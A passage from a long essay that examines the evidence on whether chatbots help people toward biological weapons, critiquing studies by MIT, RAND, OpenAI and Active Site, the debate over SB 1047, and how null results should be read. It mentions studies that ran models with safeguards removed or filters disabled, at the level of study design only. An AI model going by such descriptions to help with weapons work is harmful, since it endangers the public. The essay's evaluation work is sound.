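Apart from the date, the release describes that paper fairly well. *Dark Speculation* is easier to misread, because it says that the model "produced a range of toxic compounds", and software of this kind produces designs rather than substances. The study also has little to do with chatbots. Its model was a specialist tool used by people who knew how to use it, so its results don't show whether a chatbot would help a beginner. Citing the two studies together in a press release makes them seem to support each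 other more than they do.

Two better studies, RAND's exercise and OpenAI's trial, had been public for a year by then. Both had control groups, and both had inconclusive results. One press release is too little to establish citation bias in Greenberg's sense, which requires a systematic pattern, but this one omitted both studies while citing one that had no control group.

### A critic follows the footnotes

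Anyone checking the MIT exercise in 2025 could have found a detailed critique of it from November 2023. 1a3orn (2023), in *Propaganda or Science*, had followed every citation about biological risk in the GovAI paper to see what was at the other end. (1a3orn is the name the author uses online.)

The review applies two tests. The *substitution* test is whether a language model provides information that people couldn't easily get elsewhere. Stopping a chatbot from explaining gunpowder is pointless if an encyclopedia explains it too. The *blocker* test is whether lack of information is what stops people from making biological weapons. As 1a3orn points out, the main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is getting refined uranium, so governments control uranium rather than physics textbooks. If 99.9 percent of the difficulty of making a biological weapon lay in something other than knowledge, a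 chatbot could remove at most the remaining 0.1 percent.

Both tests are sensible, and they correspond to parts of the marginal-risk framework Kapoor and colleagues set out a few months later. The GovAI paper's sources did badly by these standards. Some were background material about what AI could do in chemistry. The reviewer considered the strongest to be statements from Anthropic, based on tests whose data the company hadn't published. The others were Sandbrink's article, which reported no experiment, and the MIT exercise. 1a3orn concluded that the most-cited paper on the subject contained no experimental evidence on the question people most often cited it for.

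That conclusion is correct about substitution. The blocker test is harder to apply, because researchers would have to follow people into a laboratory to learn what stops them, and no one had yet published a study that did this. 1a3orn reasonably said that the case was unproven. But the 99.9 percent was only an illustration, and the review doesn't show that the real figure is close to it.

While 1a3orn was writing, an overlapping group of researchers at MIT and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, released a second paper, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). They recruited 17 people, from complete non-experts to graduate students in biology, who spent one to three hours trying to learn how to obtain a historical pandemic virus while openly pretending to be terrorists. The participants used two versions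 of the same open-weight model side by side, one with its safeguards and one that developers had altered to stop it refusing.

The original version refused almost every openly malicious request, while the altered one nearly always tried to help. All but one participant found the altered version much more useful. None gathered enough information to obtain the virus, although one came very close.

This study compared a model that refuses with one that doesn't. The comparison can show how much safeguards matter and what happens when someone removes them, but not how much either version helps beyond a search engine, because no group had only a search engine and participants with the models could also search the web. Like the first paper, this one uses evidence about safeguards to support a conclusion about access to weapons. Its abstract concludes that releasing more capable future models "will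 trigger the proliferation of capabilities sufficient to acquire pandemic agents".

Gopal and colleagues answered that chatbots make information quicker and easier to understand, and that this ease affects what people attempt. They did not claim that the information was unavailable elsewhere. In response, 1a3orn rewrote their passage for an imaginary world in which internet search arrived only in 2020, replacing "LLMs" with "Google search". The argument applied equally well to search engines, yet few people would have banned them because of it.

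Almost any useful tool makes bad projects easier along with good ones, which is a good objection to an argument based on ease alone. But it leaves open how much easier, and for whom. A search engine that saves a terrorist an afternoon is a different problem from a tutor that replaces years of training, and distinguishing between them requires measurement.

### The replies

Many people replied to the review, including some whose work it criticized. The most common objection was that it attacked a claim nobody was making. The GovAI paper was about future models, and a footnote states that "we do not claim that existing models are already too risky". Seger and colleagues also write early on that current abilities arguably fall short of the critical threshold for the most extreme risks. 1a3orn accepted that the review should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future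 models, but added that the GovAI paper moves between the two, making claims about a distant future and recommendations for now.

The objection defends the paper's conclusion, but not the sources it cites. A forecast that future models will be dangerous can be right even if the 2023 models were useless, but then a study of the 2023 models does little to support it. To project a trend, researchers need to measure at least two models of different ability in the same way, and neither MIT paper did that. One of the GovAI co-authors agreed in the discussion that the review's criticism of the biology sources was valid.

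A co-author of the second MIT paper also replied, speaking only for themselves. They agreed that a group with only Google would have made the study much more rigorous, and said the team had discussed including one beforehand but decided against it. The co-author conceded that, without such a group, the paper doesn't show that current open models significantly increase the risk of bioterrorism by non-experts.

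The same author stood by the main point about future models, arguing that a chatbot is useful less for the facts it can repeat than as a cheap expert that can answer questions a beginner would otherwise take to a senior colleague. The author asked whether people confident that chatbots will never help with biological weapons would also bet that chatbots will have no effect on ordinary biology research over the next three to ten years. 1a3orn replied that a model that teaches harmless biotechnology would give a terrorist nearly the same help, so restricting only the openly dangerous answers might change very little.

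Later evidence supports the prediction better than the 2023 exercise did. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models can help people with limited training match or outperform experts on biology tasks done on a computer. This finding supports the tutoring argument, at least for written work, but the 2023 exercise still did not test that argument.

Someone at SecureBio replied that researchers in this field often have evidence they consider too dangerous to publish, so the public record looks weaker than their actual reasons. The same person admitted that this makes errors hard to correct, because a researcher may misinterpret evidence that others cannot see. 1a3orn answered that anyone who uses secret information to argue for a law should be unusually careful with the evidence they make public, and should invite critics they trust to examine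 the rest.

Secrecy is a fair reason to leave out the name of a virus or the details of a method, but a poor one for having no control group, because the scores of people who used only the internet reveal nothing dangerous. Within three months of the review, RAND had published the scores of all twelve of its teams, and OpenAI had published its participants' average gains, without revealing dangerous instructions.

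The review's most hostile charge was about funding from a single grant-maker, Open Philanthropy, which had supported most of the organizations in the chain. By 1a3orn's count, it had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, half a million to Helena, $77,000 to Sandbrink, at least $4 million to the Center for AI Safety and at least $5 million to GovAI. According to the review, either the funder sincerely wanted to know about the risk but ended up with studies that couldn't measure it, or it wanted and got citations for a policy it already favored.

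Commenters who knew the funder, Open Philanthropy, doubted that it had ordered a particular result. One, who worked at an organization it supported, said that grantees mostly chose their own projects. Others pointed out that it had also funded sceptical work, and had supported the home institute of a researcher whose paper the review praised for arguing that knowledge is not the main obstacle. Shared funding may help explain why these groups read and cite one another, but it isn't evidence that anyone ordered a result. The criticism that the exercise lacked a control group applies regardless of who paid for it.

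### What the bills asked for

The Senate release misquoted the study, but the error had no apparent effect. Markey and Budd had introduced the same bill in 2023 without citing the study, and their statements in the 2025 release repeat several sentences from 2023 almost word for word.

The bill is also modest. It would require the Secretary of Health and Human Services to prepare a strategy for responding to the misuse of AI, particularly for biological and chemical weapons. Its 2023 companion would have ordered the department to assess the risks. A small, alarming and inconclusive exercise is a good reason to order an assessment, even without a randomized trial, and a more accurate press release could have given that justification.

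Other proposals depend more on the evidence. Soice and colleagues wanted large models tested independently before release, certain publications removed from training data, and every order for synthetic DNA screened by the company making it. Specialists have known since 2006 that screening is needed, so the case for it doesn't depend on the exercise. Gopal and colleagues wanted laws making developers liable for catastrophic misuse of models they release. Seger and colleagues wanted governments to enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough, possibly through licensing and liability.

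Rules like those could keep some open-weight models from being released, and any benefits from those models would be lost. Whether the rules are worth that loss depends heavily on marginal risk, which the exercise couldn't measure. A legislator who believed that MIT students had shown chatbots helping untrained people develop pandemic viruses would have a much stronger reason to vote for such a law than one who knew that about ten people had spent an hour asking chatbots questions.

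## How null results and missing evidence were read as safety

Other people in the same debates made the opposite mistake. They took a shortage of studies, or a trial with an inconclusive result, as a sign that AI was safe. This is easy to do, because four very different statements can sound alike. For the radio trial they would be:

1. Nobody has tested whether chatbots help beginners repair radios.
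2. A trial found no statistically significant benefit.
3. A trial ruled out a large benefit.
4. Chatbots do not help beginners repair radios.

The sixty-person trial found no statistically significant benefit, but its confidence interval went up to +34 percentage points, so it didn't rule out a large one. The same trial with thousands of people could rule one out, but it still wouldn't show that chatbots are no help with repairs, because it would cover only one chatbot, one kind of radio and three hours of work.

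Ordinary phrases blur the difference between a lack of evidence and evidence of no effect. "There is no evidence that chatbots help" is true if nobody has looked, and also if fifty large trials have found nothing. "No significant difference" means a p-value above 0.05 to a statistician and "no difference worth mentioning" to almost everyone else.

### How far a null result should move a belief

Failing to find something is strong evidence that it is absent only if the search would probably have found it. Looking around a kitchen and seeing no elephant is excellent evidence that there isn't one, but seeing no mouse is weak evidence because mice are easy to miss. In a trial, the probability of detecting an effect if it exists is called statistical power.

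Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much a study's statistical power matters. Suppose a policymaker thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model gives substantial uplift. Researchers then run a study with a 5 percent false-positive rate, meaning that a harmless model has a 5 percent chance of producing a significant result.

Imagine 1,000 such models, of which 100 give substantial uplift and 900 don't. A study with 30 percent power detects 30 of the 100 dangerous models and misses 70. It also returns a null result for 855 of the 900 harmless ones. That makes 925 null results, 70 of them for dangerous models, so the policymaker's belief should fall from 10 percent to 70/925, or about 7.6 percent. With 90 percent power, the study misses only 10 dangerous models, and the belief should fall to 10/865, or about 1.2 percent. In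 general,

P(uplift | null) = *p*(1 − power) / [*p*(1 − power) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *α*)]

where *p* is the belief before the study and *α* is the false-positive rate. The same counting works for positive results:

| | 30 percent power | 90 percent power |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the study | 10% | 10% |
| After a null result | 7.6% | 1.2% |
| After a positive result | 40% | 67% |

Without a study, the belief should stay at 10 percent, so a null result from the weak study is only slightly more informative than no study. It would take seven or eight such null results to lower the belief as far as one from the strong study does. They would also have to be independent, and studies that use the same kind of participants and the same written task can all miss the same thing.

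A positive result moves the belief much further, even when the study is weak, because harmless models rarely produce one. (This assumes that researchers publish their null results too.)

The conclusion also depends on the starting point. A policymaker who began at 50 percent should still be at about 42 percent after the weak study's null result. Two people who start with different estimates can therefore read the same paper, reason correctly, and still disagree nearly as much as before.

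RAND's exercise had about a 50 percent chance of detecting an average effect of one point on its nine-point scale. A null result therefore lowers the probability of an effect that size from, say, 10 percent to about 5.5 percent. This figure is rough because the calculation uses only the result's lack of statistical significance, not the scores. It also assumes that researchers playing terrorists for seven weeks would show what a model could do for real ones.

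### How RAND described its own result

Mouton and colleagues suggested three reasons for their null result: the participants might have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, the study's design might have held the teams back, and planning a biological attack might be very hard. They acknowledged that unsuitable participants or a poor design could produce a null result whether or not the models were dangerous.

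Even so, Mouton and colleagues at RAND concluded that attack planning lay beyond the models' "capability frontier". They took the idea from research on office work, in which consultants using a language model produced work more than 40 percent better on some tasks but were 19 percent less likely to reach the right answer on a task beyond the model's abilities. The consultants' results showed a benefit on one side of the frontier and a harm on the other. Mouton and colleagues had measured neither with any confidence, so their result doesn't show which side attack planning was on. They nevertheless wrote that they had not quantified how far beyond the frontier it lay, "only that it does".

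RAND scored the operational side of the plans separately. Teams with the model called LLM A matched or beat the internet-only team in all four scenarios, by 0.88 points on average (p = 0.14), with a 95 percent interval, based on the published scores, of about -0.5 to +2.3 points. The same teams did half a point worse on biology, and Mouton and colleagues suggested that the operational advantage might be random variation. It might well be, but data compatible with a two-point gain can't establish that the models were no use for operational planning.

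Summaries tended to be worded more strongly the further they were from the data. In the abstract of a 2023 interim report on the same project, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, RAND said that AI could generate concerning text but that the operational impact was "a subject for future research". In the final report's abstract, RAND stated that the models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. This is close to accurate if readers notice "measurably", although the study measured plans rather than risk. The press release that Walsh criticized omitted "measurably" and said that language models do not increase the risk.

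The strongest version appeared in a newsletter on January 25, 2024, RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024). It told subscribers that existing models "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack". One of RAND's own teams had said in its debriefing that its model "just saves time", which is a kind of help, even if the team could have found everything in published papers. (Participants' impressions are a poor guide in either direction. Another team said it had got the information it needed from its model, and then received the lowest score of the twelve.)

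RAND added a caveat, mostly about future models. DailyAI quoted Mouton as saying that although today's models "aren't able to close the knowledge gap", later ones might. That warning is sensible, but it presents the finding about current models as settled, when the study's main uncertainty was about the models it tested.

The final report also cited a database covering 50 years, in which only 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks used a biological weapon. (The report gives this as 0.0001 percent, but it is about 0.017 percent.) The figures support the claim that such attacks are difficult, but they can't show what chatbots add, because almost all of the period came before chatbots existed. Walsh drew a better conclusion in March 2024, writing that the lack of reported cases of AI-assisted biological misuse "prevents direct evaluation" of the threat, which is why researchers had turned to experiments.

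### The committee's standard

RAND's interim report had already drawn criticism in Congress. On December 14, 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee and its subcommittees, three from each party, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up an AI Safety Institute. They included the chairman, Frank Lucas, and the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), a press release from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, quotes their complaint that findings in AI safety research are "often self-referential" and haven't gone through expert criticism and revision. They wanted NIST to hold anyone it funded to the scientific standards of other federal research.

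According to the news story *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, a footnote in the letter listed RAND's interim report as a worrying example of research that had not gone through academic peer review. The story reported that NIST was planning a partnership with RAND, which had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, which funded many of the groups that cited the MIT exercise. RAND's spokeswoman accused the committee of misrepresentation, according to an updated copy of the story, *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023).

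Asking for peer review was reasonable. But the interim report's abstract claimed very little, and the final report, a month later, reported a null result. A funder worried about catastrophe would have had little reason to ask for that result.

The letter, too, was soon cited with some distortion. In February 2024 the research institute Data & Society, in its *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024), cited it for the point that AI safety methods, and claims about AI technologies themselves, "are contested and lack scientific validity". But the complaint that the committee members publicized was about review, evidence and disagreement over definitions, and a finding that nobody has reviewed may still be valid.

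### Lofgren and Wiener

On August 7, 2024, eight months after the NIST letter, Lofgren argued about evidence again in a letter to California State Senator Scott Wiener about his bill, SB 1047 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). The bill would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm and take reasonable steps to prevent it.

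She argued that the science of AI safety was at an early stage, and that the bill relied on standards and tests that did not yet exist. In her view, it concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrable ones such as discrimination, misinformation and sexual deepfakes. She feared that developers would stop releasing open-weight models if they were liable for what other people did with them, that a required "kill switch" would deter people from building products on those models, and that companies might leave California. She supported the bill's whistleblower protections and public computing program, but asked the legislature to set the rest aside for further study.

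On catastrophic misuse, she wrote that there is "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models. She cited one source in a footnote, the paper by Kapoor and colleagues on open-weight models.

Wiener answered four days later, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He listed nine other California bills on deepfakes, discrimination and similar problems, and said that Congress had passed almost no major technology laws in decades. He wrote that his bill had been public for nearly a year and that its shutdown requirement applied only to models still in the developer's possession. He said people had also predicted that companies would leave over the state's privacy law, and had been wrong. If legislators waited for completely clear standards, he argued, they would never pass anything.

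He wrote that national security experts "have shown" that today's models were rapidly approaching a dangerous level of capability in biological weapons, and his source was a Bloomberg feature. He quoted an unnamed expert who had tested one model and found that such tools had gone from "absolute crap" to "quite good" in a year. He also cited Kevin Esvelt, who had conceived the MIT exercise and expected that AI would soon be able to create new pathogens. The rest of what he called "substantial evidence" was OpenAI's GPT-4 system card from March 2023, written testimony by Anthropic's chief executive from July 2023, and a NIST risk profile that named such weapons as an area of concern.

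It was evidence that informed people were worried. None of his nine footnotes cited a controlled study, although RAND's exercise and OpenAI's trial had been public for more than six months. Esvelt himself had been more measured in front of California lawmakers. Courthouse News reported that he called the risk small at an event about the bill, "but small does not mean zero".

Lofgren didn't cite the two controlled studies either. RAND's null result would have helped her. She could also have cited the lack of statistical significance in OpenAI's trial, and he could have cited the higher scores of the experts who used GPT-4. Citing either study would have made it harder for them to avoid discussing how little the studies could detect.

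### What Lofgren's source found

Kapoor and colleagues found current research "insufficient to effectively characterize the marginal risk" of open-weight models for several kinds of misuse, including biological weapons. They did not conclude that the risk was small. They judged six of the seven earlier analyses they examined to be incomplete, but cautioned that this meant only that those analyses did not show an increased risk on their own, not that they were flawed.

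Lofgren's sentence is defensible on its own, since "little scientific evidence" can mean that researchers have produced little, and Kapoor and colleagues themselves call the current evidence of marginal risk "weak" for several kinds of misuse. But she used it to class mass-casualty weapons as a hypothetical risk, in contrast to demonstrable ones, and so treated a lack of research as a reason for less concern. She also extended the claim to advanced models in general, although the paper is about what open-weight models add to existing technology and to closed models. Later in the letter, she addressed whether the risks of open release justified restrictions and wrote that "current evidence suggests otherwise", citing a government report that had recommended monitoring.

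The paper supports Lofgren's policy better than it supports her sentence about evidence. Kapoor and colleagues warned that developers of open-weight models can do little to control how others use the models, and that lawmakers should impose heavy compliance costs only with sufficient justification. They wanted governments to fund independent research and to consider further measures if it showed a large enough marginal risk. They also found that open-weight models already posed a considerable marginal risk of sexual deepfakes, one of the harms Lofgren wanted to prioritize.

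Kapoor and colleagues also slightly overstate two null results. In a footnote, they write that RAND and OpenAI found that language models do "not significantly increase access to information" needed for a biological attack. Neither study found a statistically significant difference, but RAND graded whole plans rather than access to information. A reader without statistical training would take the footnote to mean that the studies found little or no increase.

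### Was the standard applied evenly?

The footnote also means that Lofgren's only source on mass-casualty weapons drew on the RAND project that her committee had criticized. She was the only one of the letter's six signatories to sign the letters against SB 1047, so those letters can be used to judge only her consistency.

On August 19, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in the House, wrote to the speaker of the California State Assembly that there was a "lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). They recommended federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons, and acknowledged that recent amendments had improved the bill. Their footnotes include congressional testimony, two papers on a preprint server, news stories and an open letter from Mozilla, which campaigned for open-source AI. According to one footnote, a preprint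 had "debunked" a report of surprising new abilities in language models.

It would be unfair to make too much of the preprints, because peer reviewers at major machine-learning conferences had by then accepted both that paper and the one by Kapoor and colleagues. The 2023 letter also concerned who should receive federal research money, and that decision calls for a stricter standard than a politician's letter does.

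More importantly, Lofgren held different risks to different standards of evidence. She wanted scientific evidence of catastrophic misuse before California acted, but told Wiener, without citing a source, that there was "ample evidence" of harm from misinformation. Kapoor and colleagues had judged the disinformation analysis they reviewed incomplete too. There were certainly more real cases of AI-made misinformation than of AI-assisted biological attacks. But recorded cases are a poor test for a rare and potentially enormous harm, because few or none would exist even if the risk had risen greatly.

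CalChamber, California's chamber of commerce, told its members about Lofgren's letter the same week and quoted her contrast between hypothetical and demonstrable risks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited the letter when it wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom about the bill.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* counts eight House Democrats among those who had urged him to, but his published reasons differed from Lofgren's. He objected that the bill ignored whether an AI system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to large systems even for basic functions. Nothing in those reasons suggests that he had weighed the studies of biological risk. Lofgren welcomed the veto in *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI* (2024), saying that any framework for AI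 risk "should be based on empirical data".

### The best case for doubt

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) published the most careful version of the sceptical argument that December, in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They asked whether anyone had a sound account of how AI would increase biological risk, and a reliable way to test it. The team included researchers from universities, a research institute and the AI companies Cohere and Mistral. Kapoor and Bommasani were also on the team, so the paper isn't fully independent of the one Lofgren cited.

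The review found four studies of whether language models help people gather information and plan an attack. The MIT exercise had no internet-only comparison group. The RAND and OpenAI studies had null results. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but did not give the sample size or say whether the result was significant. The contractor Gryphon Scientific was involved in the last three studies, which weakens any argument that they confirm one another.

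Peppin and colleagues pointed out that information is only an early step. An attacker still needs materials, equipment, laboratory skill, and a way to produce and release the agent, and the team knew of no experiment that connected better information to success at any of those stages. They cited an estimate that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. The team was similarly doubtful about specialized AI tools for designing proteins and other biological molecules, which require expertise, depend on scarce data, and often perform poorly outside simulations. It knew of no case in which anyone had used one to cause harm.

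This is a strong argument against saying in 2024 that science had shown AI to be increasing the danger. It also rightly puts the burden of proof on people who make that claim, who should be able to explain how the risk has risen and point to a measurement. Peppin and colleagues also acknowledged the argument's limits. They wrote that dismissing the possibility that AI increases the danger "would be irresponsible", and recommended studies that follow the whole path from an idea to physical harm.

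But they also overstated the evidence in places. They wrote that the existing evidence "suggests there is not statistically significant uplift", which treats significance as a property of AI. Significance is a property of a particular test, so a larger trial could find a significant difference with the same models. They also wrote in the caption of their table of studies that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase in risk. But the table lists the significance of the Claude 3 result as unclear, and RAND's AI-assisted teams scored slightly lower on average than the others.

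They head their conclusion with Carl Sagan's line that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In Bayesian terms, an extraordinary claim is one that starts with a very low probability, and it is debatable whether this one should. One might expect a system that can explain biology to students to explain it to a malicious student too. Someone who starts from that expectation will need much stronger null results than RAND's or OpenAI's to be reassured.

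By 2026, researchers had measured large gains in later trials of novices doing biology tasks on a computer, so it is no longer true that controlled studies have failed to find uplift in biological knowledge work. The point about the rest of the path has held up better, because Amazon found no material uplift in biological attack plans and the models in the 2025 laboratory trial often gave novices wrong advice.

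The newer trials tested newer models, so they don't prove that Peppin and colleagues were wrong about the models of 2024, but they make the paper a poor source for claims about current ones. Peppin and colleagues concluded that biological harm from AI was "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", and models released after they wrote that are now in everyday use.

In late 2025, RAND published a paper by Brent and McKelvey that went to the other extreme. They challenged the idea that hands-on skill is a major barrier, partly by citing a Norwegian terrorist who had carried out complex chemical work to make a bomb. They asked three models from 2024 about a difficult laboratory task, judged the instructions accurate, and concluded that models could already guide motivated users toward biological weapons. They had no control group, and the abstract doesn't mention anyone following the instructions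 in a laboratory. People can now cite RAND for either position, since its earlier newsletter says AI models cannot help plan a biological attack and this paper's title says they increase the risk of biological weapons.

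## From written tests to laboratory work

Brent and McKelvey judged that three models gave accurate laboratory instructions, but instructions are useful only to someone who can follow them. In 2025, researchers began testing whether beginners can do so.

If the organisers of the radio trial had set a written exam on radio faults instead of handing out broken radios, a beginner with a chatbot might have got full marks and still burned a hole in the circuit board while repairing a radio. The exam would have had poor *construct validity*, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability that matters. *External validity* is the degree to which a result holds for other people, AI models and dates. The actual trial has good construct validity because people have to repair radios, but its result might not hold for retired engineers or next year's chatbots.

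A written test of AI in biology can cover the newest model but involves no laboratory work. Laboratory trials get closer to the ability that matters, but they usually cover older models.

### Troubleshooting on paper

The best-known quiz is the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 benchmark of troubleshooting questions about virology experiments. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. That figure is the share of experts o3 beat, not its score on the test. The experts averaged only about 22 percent, on questions that required them to pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten.

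The result is good evidence that o3 could answer questions virologists wrote in technical language. But a novice whose experiment has failed may not know how to describe what went wrong, and may not notice when the model's answer is mistaken.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities tested what novices could do with such models. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between AI and the ordinary internet. Another 47, who could program but were new to biology, worked on longer computer tasks, usually one each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most complex tasks.

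Novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI averaged 28 percent, compared with 5 percent for those without. They also scored higher than the experts on this test, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The claim that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87) comes from this study. Novices scored about 5 percent without AI and just over 17 percent with it, which is roughly three and a half times as high. The 4.16 figure is larger because it is an *odds ratio*. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 5 percent becomes 5/95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which convert back to a chance of 0.219/1.219, or about 18 percent.

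The gain is large either way. But novices with AI still got more than four out of five answers wrong, and when they said they were completely certain, they were right about 45 percent of the time.

The written results also depend on just ten people. Testing each person under both conditions is an efficient way to compare the conditions, because it cancels out differences in ability, but ten people can't represent novices in general. Some participants already had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them.

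On the one set of tasks without a gain, novices scored 53 percent with AI and 58 percent without it. The researchers had given them the key scientific paper, and suspect that this left them with a reading exercise instead of a search. If so, part of AI's benefit on other tasks may have come from finding the right source. (The researchers had also left out part of the instructions by accident, so this result is shaky.)

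In their discussion, the researchers write that AI may be lowering the barrier of "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge". *Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words, such as recognising when a dish of cells looks unhealthy. A written test can't show whether someone has acquired it. A few paragraphs later, the researchers acknowledge that it is still an open question how their findings carry over to a physical laboratory.

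### Ten employees, then 153 novices

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Three of the five who had ChatGPT succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about half the time.

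An expert helped participants who got stuck, so the pilot doesn't show how they would have managed alone. The results after second attempts also contain a mistake, since the paper reports three successes in the control group but its own account adds up to two.

The researchers' observations are more useful than the scores. An earlier version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button. The version in the final study seemed to avoid this mistake, but its long answers slowed people down.

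Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The research nonprofit Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

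The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory with goals but no instructions. Their tasks stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence and used a virus that can't replicate on its own. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Hong and colleagues had registered their main endpoint in advance: completing all three core tasks. These were the results:

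| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row counts the nine people who succeeded, five without AI and four with it (p = 0.759). Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. Active Site's plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, notes that one or two lucky participants could change this result.

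None of the differences on individual tasks was statistically significant in the full sample, although the difference in growing cells came close (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 percent of those with AI succeeded at that task, compared with 63 percent of those without it, a significant difference (p = 0.025). This comparison is less reliable because the people who kept attending may differ between the groups in ways that random assignment no longer evens out.

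This trial and the study of written tasks used many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. Differences between models therefore can't easily explain why only one of the two studies found a large gain.

### How large an effect the trial could miss

Hong and colleagues had planned for a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect, assuming that 19 percent of the internet-only group and 40 percent of the AI group would finish. The work turned out to be much harder, and only 6.6 percent of the internet-only group finished. At that rate, the sample-size formula applied earlier to OpenAI's trial implies that AI would have had to raise success to about 22 percent for their trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, and their own calculations imply a 73 percent chance of detecting a rise to about 17 percent. They imply only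 a 36 percent chance of detecting a rise to about 12 percent, so the trial would probably have missed a near-doubling of the success rate.

The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the control group's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true control rate is 6.6 percent, that interval corresponds to a success rate of about 1.6 to 17 percent with AI. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence against a tripling of novices' success, but not against a doubling.

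Hong and colleagues also built a statistical model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They used it to estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent *credible interval* from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model is right, there is a 95 percent probability that the true value lies in that range, and about an 86 percent probability that AI helped at all. But they did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the result for the endpoint they chose in advance.

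The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of the AI group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because the same people were tested throughout and anyone who failed an early step couldn't reach the later ones. In a second model, which took the order of steps into account, the estimated probability that AI helped people get further was between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task.

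It's hard to say how much partial progress matters. Hong and colleagues argue that people who get further are more likely to finish eventually, which seems plausible for someone with more than eight weeks. But an unfinished procedure produces nothing, and on the DNA task the AI group led at every step except the last.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Success rates may have been low because novices lacked tacit knowledge. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique rather than just describe it. Over the weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the internet-only group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

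Growing cells depends heavily on tacit knowledge, yet it was one of the tasks at which novices did best. More than half of the internet-only group learned to do it without a teacher, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected. Assembling DNA was the only task at which the AI group did worse than the internet-only group. It starts with choosing the right pieces, which a model could in principle do on a screen.

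Rodriguez and colleagues examined that task more closely in November 2026. Sixty people in the AI group had ordered materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of those 56 succeeded, so the obstacle seemed to be laboratory skill. But many of the 56 had ordered the right pieces of DNA along with others. According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on part may have been as high as 41 percent rather than 21 percent. However, the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, in which case the others would have done worse even with the right pieces.

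Participants may also have used the models badly. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could examine photographs of an experiment. But people who uploaded more images, or used AI more overall, did no better at growing cells, so it is unclear whether better habits would have helped.

These explanations support different policies. Better models won't soon remove the obstacle if it is a lack of manual skill. But if the obstacle is bad advice, companies are already working to fix it, because biologists want correct advice too.

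Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA task and let participants work on the steps separately, which made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. But participants also had only 156 hours, couldn't study at home and couldn't ask anyone for help, which made it harder. A co-author of the trial wrote for METR that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate what AI does in the real world.

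### What the forecasters expected

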